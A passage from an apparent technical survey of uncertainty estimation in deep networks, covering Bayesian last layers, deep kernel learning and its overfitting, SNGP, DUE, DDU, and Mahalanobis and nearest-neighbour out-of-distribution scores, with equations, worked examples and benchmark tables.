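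The reverse can also happen when a layer discards colour but keeps shape. If the cars in the training set have many shapes, the within-class variance is high and NC1 can be well above 0.2. But a car in a colour absent from training has the same representation as a familiar car of that shape, and so the same predictive variance.

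## A Gaussian process on the last hidden layer

The output layer of most networks is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. The least compute-intensive way to give such a network error bars is to freeze every earlier layer and treat only the output weights as uncertain. This Bayesian last layer is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, and it works on any trained network with some labelled data available.

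### Bayesian regression on frozen features

Take a regression network with $D$ units in its last hidden layer. With the representations held fixed, the model is

$$y_i = e_L(x_i)^\top w + \varepsilon_i, \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the prior covariance of the output weights, often a multiple of the identity matrix, and not the feature covariance that the collapse measures use. A constant 1 appended to each representation takes care of the offset. Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times D$ matrix whose rows are the training representations. Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian posterior over the weights,

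$$w \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} P^{-1}\Phi^\top y,\; P^{-1}\right), \qquad P = \Sigma^{-1} + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top \Phi ,$$

and the latent variance at a test input with representation $e_*$ is

$$v_* = e_*^\top P^{-1} e_* .$$

Each training example adds to $P$ along the direction of its representation, so uncertainty shrinks in the directions that the training data occupy and stays at its prior level elsewhere.

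This model is a GP because the function $g(x) = e_L(x)^\top w$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Their mean is zero and their covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(g(x), g(x')\bigr) = e_L(x)^\top\, \mathbb{E}[w w^\top]\, e_L(x') = e_L(x)^\top \Sigma\, e_L(x').$$

Putting this kernel into the general GP formulas gives the same mean and variance as above, but requires inverting an $n \times n$ matrix instead of the $D \times D$ matrix $P$. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so $P$ has about 4 million entries and the kernel matrix would have about 1.6 trillion.

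Unlike the RBF kernel, a linear kernel does not measure distance from the data. Suppose the layer has one unit, the prior variance of its weight is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the only training point has feature value 1. Then the posterior precision is $P = 1 + 10 = 11$, and the latent variance at feature value $z$ is $z^2/11$. That is 0.09 at the training point, 2.27 at $z = 5$, and 0 at $z = 0$, where there are no data. An unfamiliar input that leaves most units near zero therefore gets a low variance. With two units and every training representation at $(1, 0)$, a test input at $(0, 1)$ keeps its prior variance of 1, no matter how many training examples there are. The variance is therefore useful for detecting new directions in feature space but poor for detecting gaps between clusters of data.

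### Classifiers and the last-layer Laplace approximation

A classifier's targets are classes, so the posterior over its output weights is no longer Gaussian. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights, with a covariance that matches the curvature of the log posterior there. A network trained with weight decay already has approximately those weights in its output layer, so only the covariance is missing. With two classes, and $p_i$ as the network's probability for one of them on training example $i$, its inverse is

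$$P = \Sigma^{-1} + \sum_{i} p_i (1 - p_i)\, e_L(x_i)\, e_L(x_i)^\top .$$

The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ is 0.25 for an example on the decision boundary and about 0.0001 for one that the network classifies with probability 0.9999. If the network is nearly certain about all its training data, those data add very little to $P$, and the prior largely determines the network's uncertainty.

The predicted probability is the class probability averaged over the Gaussian uncertainty in the score. If the score has mean $m$ and variance $v$, a standard approximation to this average is the sigmoid function (the two-class softmax) of $m / \sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}$. For example, the earlier two-class network with an output weight of 2 gave a probability of 0.99995 at feature value 5, where it had no training data. If the weight has a posterior variance of 1, the score there has mean 10 and variance 25, and the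 probability falls to 0.95. The probability stays below 0.97 however large the feature value becomes. At feature value 1, inside the training range, it changes only from 0.88 to 0.84. A GP with an RBF kernel would return to a probability of 0.5 far from the data, because its mean returns to zero there.

The practical gains depend on the network. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested several last-layer methods on it. Last-layer Laplace had an ECE of 0.044 and a plain Bayesian last layer 0.046. Their AUROCs for telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers were 0.84 and 0.88, respectively. For telling them from CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data, the AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.62.

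### From fixed features to deep kernel learning

Running a GP on learned features is older than modern deep learning. In *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a deep belief net, a stack of layers trained one at a time to model unlabelled data, and put a Gaussian kernel on its top-layer features. On high-dimensional, highly structured data, this worked much better than a similar kernel on the raw input. Adjusting the net's weights on the labelled task improved the results further.

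Snoek and colleagues used a Bayesian last layer for Bayesian optimization in *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Bayesian optimization uses a model's predictions and uncertainties to choose the next experiment, such as the next training settings to try. They trained a network with an ordinary linear output layer, then replaced that layer with Bayesian linear regression and kept the other weights fixed at their trained values.

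In both approaches the features come mainly from a separate training objective. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Kernel Learning*, instead trained the network for the GP. They treated every network weight as a kernel hyperparameter and maximised the GP's log marginal likelihood over all of them at once. The gradient with respect to the kernel value of training inputs $i$ and $j$ is

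$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial K_{ij}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\alpha_i \alpha_j - \bigl[(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\bigr]_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad \alpha = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y,$$

and backpropagation carries it from the kernel matrix into the network. Each $\alpha_i$ is the GP's error on training point $i$ divided by the noise variance. The product $\alpha_i\alpha_j$ therefore moves two inputs closer together if the GP errs in the same direction on both, and further apart if it errs in opposite directions. The remaining term does not contain the targets at all. If there are only two training points and their similarity is positive, that term always pushes them closer.

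Wilson and colleagues used fully connected networks that narrowed to two features on standard regression datasets. On Kin40k, which has 40,000 examples, the root mean squared error was 0.34 for a GP with an RBF kernel, 0.11 for a network alone and 0.05 for the RBF deep kernel. On the Parkinsons data, however, a GP with a more flexible kernel on the raw inputs had an error of 0.00, against 0.29 for the deep kernel. These errors measure the accuracy of the predictions, not the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Wilson and colleagues also state that the model's complexity "is automatically calibrated through the marginal likelihood", with no need for regularization or a validation set.

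*Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to classification and to training on small batches. It used inducing points and a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, with as many as 6 million training points.

### Why training through the marginal likelihood can overfit

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested whether the marginal likelihood really protects a deep kernel from overfitting. Their argument starts by factoring out the signal variance, writing $K + \sigma^2 I = \sigma_f^2 M$. The matrix $M$ then depends on the network weights, the length-scales and the ratio of noise to signal. Up to a constant,

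$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{n}{2}\log \sigma_f^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert M\rvert - \frac{y^\top M^{-1} y}{2\sigma_f^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives $\sigma_f^2 = y^\top M^{-1} y / n$. At that value the last term, which measures the fit to the data, equals $-n/2$ for any network. Differences in marginal likelihood between trained models therefore come from the other two terms. Ober and colleagues argue that there is little freedom to reduce $\sigma_f$ without harming the fit, so training mainly reduces $\lvert M \rvert$. It does this by making the training points as correlated as possible, including points that there is no reason to consider similar.

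Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that the best $\sigma_f^2$ is not a fixed number because it contains $y^\top M^{-1} y$, so the data fit still affects the first term. They add that the same argument would imply that an ordinary RBF kernel always learns an enormous length-scale, which does not happen.

The objection is right that the marginal likelihood does not favour merging points whose targets disagree. Suppose the network raises the correlation between two training points from 0 to 1, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1. If both targets are 1, the log marginal likelihood rises by 1.52. If the targets are 1 and −1, it falls by 1.52, because the determinant term improves by 0.88 but the best signal variance rises from 0.91 to 10, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.40. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain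 feature collapse by arguing that only the determinant is left to improve near convergence, and their explanation needs the same correction.

The correction does not remove the danger, however, because a large network can score well on both terms at once. With enough parameters, it can output each training input's target, including the measurement noise, as its feature. A linear kernel on that feature then fits every target exactly, and the log marginal likelihood rises without limit as the fitted noise variance approaches zero. An RBF kernel on the raw inputs has too few settings to do this.

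The experiments of Ober and colleagues also stand, since the 2025 reply contains no new ones. They first fitted a GP to 200 points of a one-dimensional problem, using two features from a small network as its inputs. The fit was jagged and extrapolated wildly, and the prior correlation between nearly all pairs of inputs was close to 1. The same network trained on squared error overfitted less. On five regression benchmarks, deep kernels trained on the full dataset at every step overfitted badly, in most cases more than plain networks. Training on small random batches helped, even though it usually gave a worse objective value. On the Energy dataset, the objective per data point was 3.01 with full batches, 1.21 with small ones and −0.07 for an ordinary GP.

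They then predicted age from 23,708 face photographs with a ResNet-18 and compared three models: the plain network, a GP added to the trained network with its weights frozen, and the same GP after the network and GP were trained further together. In the table, a higher log likelihood is better, and the bound is the lower bound on the marginal likelihood that joint training maximises.

| Model | Batch size | Bound | Training log likelihood | Test log likelihood |
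|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100 | – | 1.81 | −48.73 |
| GP, frozen network | 100 | 1.05 | 1.16 | −7.55 |
| GP, frozen network | 200 | 0.75 | 0.82 | −5.36 |
| GP, joint training | 100 | 1.03 | 1.20 | −4.74 |
| GP, joint training | 200 | 1.43 | 1.60 | −10.43 |

Doubling the batch size improved the bound and the training score of the jointly trained model but worsened its test score. Each figure averages only three runs, and the standard errors of the GP models' test scores range from 1.4 to 4.8, so the ranking of the two GP models is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, where the standard errors are tiny, the pattern is the same. When the batch size rose from 100 to 500, the test log likelihood of joint training fell from −1.13 to −1.45, while that of the frozen version rose from −1.14 to −1.07. A GP on the last layer reduced the overfitted network's overconfidence but did not remove it, since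 even the frozen version had an ECE of 0.13 or more, against 0.18 for the plain network.

*Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) accepts the finding that such a model can overfit and still have a low complexity penalty. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with performance on new data. They recommend joint training, pre-training followed by fine-tuning, or a frozen network, depending on the problem.

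Ober and colleagues found that averaging over many settings of the network's weights, instead of picking the best one, completely fixed the one-dimensional fit. A version for images that needs less computation gave the GP model a test log likelihood of −1.11 on CIFAR-10, compared with −1.89 for a plain network given the same treatment. But it requires storing many copies of the weights and running them all at test time, which a last-layer GP is meant to avoid.

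### Constraining the features during training

A remedy that needs less computation is to keep a single network and limit how much its layers can shrink or stretch distances, which brings the last layer closer to the bi-Lipschitz condition. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) does this without a GP, using a method called DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification). DUQ stores one centroid per class in feature space, a moving average of that class's representations. An input's score for a class decays with its distance from the class's centroid, and the input's uncertainty is one minus its highest score. During training, a penalty pushes the size of the gradient with respect to the input towards a fixed value. Penalising only gradients that are too large did not improve the uncertainty on a two-dimensional test problem, because the network could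 still ignore changes in the input.

DUQ is difficult to train. van Amersfoort and colleagues found that it took 3.5 times as long to train as a standard network. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a ResNet-50 did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty. DUQ's loss also does not extend to regression. *probly* (2026), a software library of uncertainty methods, still includes DUQ but notes that DUQ's score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

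Spectral normalization constrains the weights directly. The largest singular value of a weight matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector. At every training step the method estimates this value, and if the estimate exceeds a chosen bound $c$, it rescales the matrix to bring it down to $c$. This only prevents stretching. Protection against squeezing comes from residual connections, in which a block outputs its input plus a correction, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, the triangle inequality gives

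$$(1 - \alpha)\lVert x - x'\rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert \le (1 + \alpha)\lVert x - x'\rVert ,$$

since the correction can cancel at most a share $\alpha$ of the original difference. The factors of successive blocks multiply, so the guarantee is weak in a deep network. In practice it often doesn't apply, because good accuracy in convolutional networks needs a bound above 1.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, combine this constraint with a GP output layer. Their method, SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), has these steps:

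1. Replace the output layer with a fixed random layer that computes $\sqrt{2/m}\,\cos(-W h + b)$ from the last hidden layer's output $h$, where $m$ is the number of random features (1,024 in their experiments). The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$. Inner products of these features approximate an RBF kernel on $h$.
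2. Train the hidden layers and a linear output layer on the random features with the usual classification loss, and apply spectral normalization after every update.
3. In the final epoch, add up the Laplace precision matrix $P$ over the training data, with the random features in place of $e_L(x_i)$, and invert it.
4. For a test input, compute the mean and variance of each class score and average the softmax probabilities over ten random draws of the scores.

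SNGP is therefore a last-layer Laplace approximation with an added fixed random layer, which makes the kernel depend on distance. Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a residual image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with and without each component. They measured calibration on clean images and on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones. They measured OOD detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is 1 for a perfect detector.

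| Model | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUPR, SVHN as OOD | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 3.91 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 5.20 |
| GP output layer only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 5.58 |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 6.25 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 38.10 |

Either ingredient alone improved OOD detection but made calibration slightly worse. Only the combination improved both, and its accuracy was 95.9%, against 96.0% for the standard network. In another experiment, the language model BERT was trained to recognise 150 kinds of chatbot request and then tested with requests of other kinds mixed in. SNGP detected these other requests with an AUROC of 0.969, against 0.897 for standard BERT and 0.964 for an ensemble.

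With random features, the uncertainty estimates far from the data get worse as the dataset grows. A cosine does not decay to zero away from the data, so every training example reduces uncertainty about weights that also affect predictions in distant regions. With a finite number of features, enough data determine all the weights, and the variance shrinks everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem. Outside the range of the data, SNGP's error bars were wide after 1,000 training points, but after a million they were as narrow as inside it.

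Their own method, DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), keeps the spectral normalization but uses inducing points, which preserve the exact GP's behaviour away from the data. It first runs a sample of the training data through the untrained network, clusters the resulting features to place the inducing points, and sets the length-scale to the average distance between features. It then trains the network, the kernel settings and the inducing points together on the lower bound. Unlike SNGP, DUE also constrains the batch normalization layers, which can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10.

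At distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, DUE had an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.940 for SNGP, 0.932 for a standard network and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE was also tested on a regression task with about 750 data points, where it predicted how much individual infants benefit from a health programme. When the model handed the 10% most uncertain cases to an expert, its error on the rest was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when it handed over a random 10%.

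SNGP's advantage over simpler models is smaller in other researchers' experiments. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' comparison, it beat the standard network by 0.008, about the size of the standard errors. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, using a weaker CIFAR-10 network, measured an AUROC of 0.85 for SNGP on SVHN. A plain Bayesian last layer, which needs no retraining, reached 0.88. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats a 2022 warning that the reliability of these single-network methods depends on architecture and training choices. The warning also covers DDU, which fits a density to the features of a network trained with spectral normalization.

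The constraint adds little training time per epoch (107 seconds for DUE against 103 for a standard network). The main drawback is having to retrain the network, with the original data and enough computing power, and accept a small loss of accuracy (95.6% for DUE against 96.2%). A user who has downloaded a finished model can rarely retrain it.

### Faster GP output layers

*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) reduces the computation a GP output layer needs without changing this basic design. It gives each feature its own one-dimensional GP and adds the results. Each GP uses the Laplace kernel $\exp(-\theta\lvert x - x'\rvert)$ and a fixed, evenly spaced grid of inducing points. The paper derives basis functions for this kernel, most of which are zero at any given input, so only 9 basis functions affect a prediction with 129 inducing points, and only 12 with 1,025.

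Zhao and colleagues trained their model, which uses the small transformer DistilBERT, on the same kind of chatbot requests that Liu and colleagues used. An epoch took 3.4 minutes, compared with 9.4 for stochastic variational deep kernel learning, and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests was 0.859, compared with 0.841. Both AUROCs are well below the 0.969 that SNGP reached on the larger BERT, although the studies' set-ups differ. On CIFAR-100, adding the GP to a pre-trained ResNet-34 and fine-tuning reduced the ECE from 8.7% to 3.5%, but an epoch took more than twice as long as for the network alone.

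Adding one-dimensional GPs can weaken OOD detection, because the model assigns low uncertainty to new combinations of familiar feature values, even if no training example resembles them. For example, if the training data include the feature pairs $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, an additive model can predict the value at $(1,1)$ by adding the values at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and subtracting the value at $(0,0)$.

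### Whether the last layer is enough

A Bayesian last layer treats every weight below the output as known exactly. The usual way to include the others is to linearise the network around its trained weights. The feature vector of an input is then the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, and the inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The gradient with respect to the output weights is simply $e_L(x)$, so with a prior variance of 1 for every weight the full kernel splits into two parts:

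$$\kappa_{\text{full}}(x, x') = e_L(x)^\top e_L(x') + \phi(x)^\top \phi(x'),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient with respect to all the earlier weights. A last-layer method keeps only the first part.

Joseph Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that it usually is. They first compared the marginal likelihoods of the two kernels in randomly initialised networks, as the layer widths and the number of data points grow in proportion. The last-layer kernel was worse only when the data points far outnumbered the units in the last layer. This is common, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, has 626 images per unit. But when they trained small networks, the last-layer kernel ended up with the better marginal likelihood.

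The theory is limited evidence about real networks because it assumes random weights and random targets unrelated to the inputs. No choice of 2,048 output weights can reproduce such targets for a million images. In a real network, training produces features from which the output weights can predict the targets.

The experiments are stronger evidence. The paper's algorithm draws a sample from either model by adding random noise to the trained weights and then fitting the linearised network to the training data again. The spread between samples measures epistemic uncertainty. The last-layer version had the lower NLL on seven of nine regression datasets, though often by less than the variation between runs. On image classifiers up to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, neither version was consistently better at flagging wrong answers or OOD images, and deep ensembles did best where there was enough compute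 to run them. The paper also tested GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.823 with the last layer and 0.842 with all layers, a difference within the noise. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 GB of memory, against 2.55 hours and 71 GB for all layers.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues start from the opposite view, that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. Their method approximates the missing gradients by a linear function of the last layer, $\phi(x) \approx A\, e_L(x)$, and finds the matrix $A$ by least squares on the training data. The full kernel then becomes

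$$\kappa_{\text{full}}(x, x') \approx e_L(x)^\top (I + A^\top A)\, e_L(x').$$

This is a Bayesian last layer with prior covariance $\Sigma = I + A^\top A$ instead of $I$, so a prediction takes the same amount of computation as before. Estimating the matrices from a random subset of the training data saves further time and hardly changes the results.

The variance is never lower than in the plain version, because a larger $\Sigma$ makes the precision $P$ smaller. In the one-unit example, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 increases the latent variance at the training point only from 0.09 to 0.10, but in a direction without data it increases the variance from 1 to 4.

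The method improved on the plain Bayesian last layer in every reported comparison. On the Concrete regression data, the NLL fell from 3.39 to 3.10. On a wine dataset, the AUROC for telling white wines from the red ones in the training data rose from 0.88 to 0.96, and on CIFAR-10 the ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029. The largest gain was in a simulated decision task where a good policy has to explore to find a rare high reward. On its hardest setting, the plain version lost 55.8% as much reward as random choice, while the new method lost 21.8% as much.

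However, the earlier layers may not be needed for these gains. In the same tables, a method that is Bayesian only in the last layer but fits its posterior by variational inference comes close, with 24.4% on the hardest decision task and an AUROC of 0.95 on the wines. The plain version may therefore have done worse mostly because its prior was badly chosen. This would also help to reconcile the two papers. The algorithm of Joseph Wilson and colleagues has a scale setting that multiplies all the variances, so it can correct a last layer whose variances are uniformly too small, and their AUROC scores do not depend on that scale.

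So far, a last-layer GP with a well-chosen prior appears to perform almost as well as linearising the whole network, and takes perhaps a tenth of the running time. An ensemble outperforms both in most of these comparisons.

The approximation of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also loses one advantage of the full kernel. The true gradients $\phi(x)$ depend on the activations of the earlier layers, so they can differ between two inputs with the same last-layer representation. The approximated gradients $A\,e_L(x)$ are identical for such inputs, so the corrected last layer is as vulnerable to feature collapse as the plain one.

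## Density and distance scores at a chosen layer

A Bayesian last layer can give a low variance to an input that resembles no training example, because its variance is lowest for representations near the origin. A density model avoids this by measuring how far a representation lies from the training representations. It needs no change to the network and works with any layer, so one can choose a layer whose representations have not yet collapsed.

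### Two uncertainties from one density

Write $z = e_k(x)$ for the representation at the chosen layer. The usual density has one Gaussian per class. For each class $c$ one computes the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its training representations, and its share $\pi_c$ of the training examples. The density of a new representation is then

$$p(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c).$$

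Postels and colleagues take $-\log p(z)$, the surprise at seeing this representation, as the epistemic uncertainty. The same Gaussians also give class probabilities through Bayes' rule, and the entropy of these probabilities is the aleatoric uncertainty:

$$p(c \mid z) = \frac{\pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)}{p(z)}, \qquad h(z) = -\sum_c p(c \mid z) \log p(c \mid z).$$

The method groups the training examples by the label the network predicts rather than the true label, so the density describes the network's behaviour. For regression, which has no classes, it replaces the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one.

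Suppose a layer has one unit and two equally common classes, with means −1 and 1 and a variance of 0.25 each.

| Feature value | Squared distance to the nearest class, in units of its variance | $-\log p(z)$ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 2.23 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 36 | 18.92 | 0.00 |

The input at 0 is ambiguous, and its entropy of 0.69 is the largest possible for two classes. The input at 4 resembles neither class, but its entropy is zero because one class is even further away than the other. Softmax probabilities have the same problem, so the entropy is meaningful only where the density is ordinary.

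The middle column is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which in several dimensions is

$$M_c(z) = (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c).$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the spread of the class's features in that direction. If the features of a class have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.1 along another, a step of length 1 along the first axis adds 0.25 to the squared distance, and the same step along the second adds 100. With one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, ranking inputs by their smallest $M_c(z)$ is the same as ranking them by the density of the closest class.

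A covariance matrix shared by all classes is less flexible than one per class but much easier to estimate. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last hidden layer. As a result, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse unless one reduces the number of dimensions or adds a small constant to the diagonal. The shared matrix avoids this problem because it uses the images of all classes.

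### Distances and neighbours

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, made the Mahalanobis distance a standard score for trained classifiers. They justified the Gaussian shape with a piece of algebra. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the terms that are quadratic in $z$ cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

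$$\log p(c \mid z) = z^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c + \log \pi_c + \text{const}.$$

This is linear in $z$, like the output layer of a softmax classifier. The argument shows only that Gaussian features are compatible with a softmax layer, since many other distributions lead to the same linear form. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest distance was as accurate as the network's softmax, which is better evidence that the Gaussians fit reasonably well.

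They added two refinements. The first shifts the test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The second averages each feature map over the image, computes the distance at many layers, and takes a weighted sum of the layers' scores. The table gives their results for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data. The last column is FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

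| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN (softmax with rescaled scores and adjusted images) | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer, adjusted images | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis, all layers, adjusted images | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The plain distance at the last layer did worse than ODIN, so most of the gain came from the refinements. The layer weights come from a logistic regression trained to separate familiar from abnormal validation samples, and users may not have samples of the kind of abnormal input they will encounter. Lee and colleagues report that tuning on training data alone preserved performance, but later comparisons have mostly used the version tuned on OOD data.

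A score can also be based on nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian density. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the $k$ training points closest to the test input at each layer and collects their labels. The nonconformity of a candidate label is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. The label's p-value is the share of examples in a held-out, labelled calibration set that are at least as nonconforming. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and one minus the second-highest p-value is its confidence.

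For example, suppose we take five neighbours in each of three layers, and 12 of the 15 are dogs and 3 are cats. The label "dog" has a nonconformity of 3 and "cat" has 12. If 40 of 100 calibration examples have a nonconformity of 3 or more, and 2 have 12 or more, the prediction is "dog" with a credibility of 0.40 and a confidence of 0.98.

Papernot and McDaniel tested this with 75 neighbours per layer on MNIST, SVHN and a set of traffic signs. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the networks' own. On geometrically transformed images and images from classes absent from training, average credibility was below 10%, while the networks' softmax confidence was between 20% and 50%.

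Credibility is better read as a test of whether the input is familiar than as the probability that the prediction is right. For an input from the same source as the calibration set, the p-value of its true label is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, apart from ties, so a credibility of 0.40 is unremarkable for a correct prediction. This is probably why the softmax looked better calibrated in their plots of accuracy against stated confidence.

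Neighbour methods make no assumption about the shape of the density, but they have to store the representation of every training point. *COMBOOD* (2026) compares the two approaches on the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and reports that the distance to the nearest neighbours was more accurate and faster to compute than the Mahalanobis distance, for OOD data both close to the training set and far from it. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the opposite accuracy ranking in a comparison covering photographs, medical scans and industrial images, with an average AUROC of 0.847 for the neighbour distance and 0.865 for the Mahalanobis distance.

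### Keeping the density apart from the prediction

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) asked whether SNGP and DUQ get their results from their special output layers or from their constrained features. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax layer. It trains a residual network with spectral normalization, fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class's features $z$ in the last hidden layer, and uses $-\log p(z)$ to measure epistemic uncertainty. For inputs with an ordinary density, softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

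They do not take the class probabilities from the Gaussians because of a conflict of objectives. The log probability that the model gives to a training example splits into two parts:

$$\log p(z, c) = \log p(c \mid z) + \log p(z).$$

Fitting the class means and covariances maximises the sum of these parts, but good class probabilities require maximising the first alone, as ordinary softmax training does, and a good density requires maximising the second alone. The entropy $h(z)$ of Postels and colleagues is therefore unlikely to be well calibrated. They tested it by removing the most uncertain images step by step and plotting the accuracy on the rest, which checks only how the entropy ranks the images. By that test, the entropy from deep layers was about as good as the softmax entropy, and the entropy from shallow layers was sometimes poor.

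On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, DDU separated SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy, 0.940 for SNGP and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. On CIFAR-100, which is closer to the training data, DDU reached 0.913, softmax entropy 0.894 and the ensemble 0.921. Each figure is an average over 25 training runs. For models trained on ImageNet, Mukhoti and colleagues tested on ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a ResNet-50, softmax entropy scored 0.514, close to chance, while DDU's density reached 0.713 and an ensemble of three reached at most 0.624.

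They also tested the split between the two uncertainties in active learning, where a model chooses which examples people should label next. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits, such as a shape between a 4 and a 9, for every clear one. A label for an ambiguous digit teaches the model little, so a good method should choose unfamiliar inputs over those that are only ambiguous. The model reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples when it chose by density, but its accuracy never rose above about 50% when it chose by softmax entropy.

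These results depend on the constrained features. On ImageNet-O, the last-layer density of VGG-16, an older image classifier without residual connections, had an AUROC of 0.543, compared with 0.606 for a VGG-16 ensemble. DDU therefore still needs a suitable architecture and its own training run, which a user of an already trained network cannot provide.

### Why depth helps in one test and hurts in another

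The remaining option is to fit the density at a different layer. Postels and colleagues tested this on a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, with no constraint on the features. At each of four depths, they reduced the dimension of the activations with principal component analysis, fitted a mixture of five Gaussians per class, and used $-\log p(z)$ to detect OOD images. The table's values are AUROCs averaged over five training runs, and its last column is for an ensemble of ten networks.

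| Trained on | OOD data | Layer 1 | Layer 4 (MNIST) or 9 | Layer 7 (MNIST) or 19 | Layer 10 (MNIST) or 34 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.922 | 0.855 | 0.811 | 0.896 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.907 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 | 0.824 |
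| CIFAR-10 | White noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 | 0.999 |

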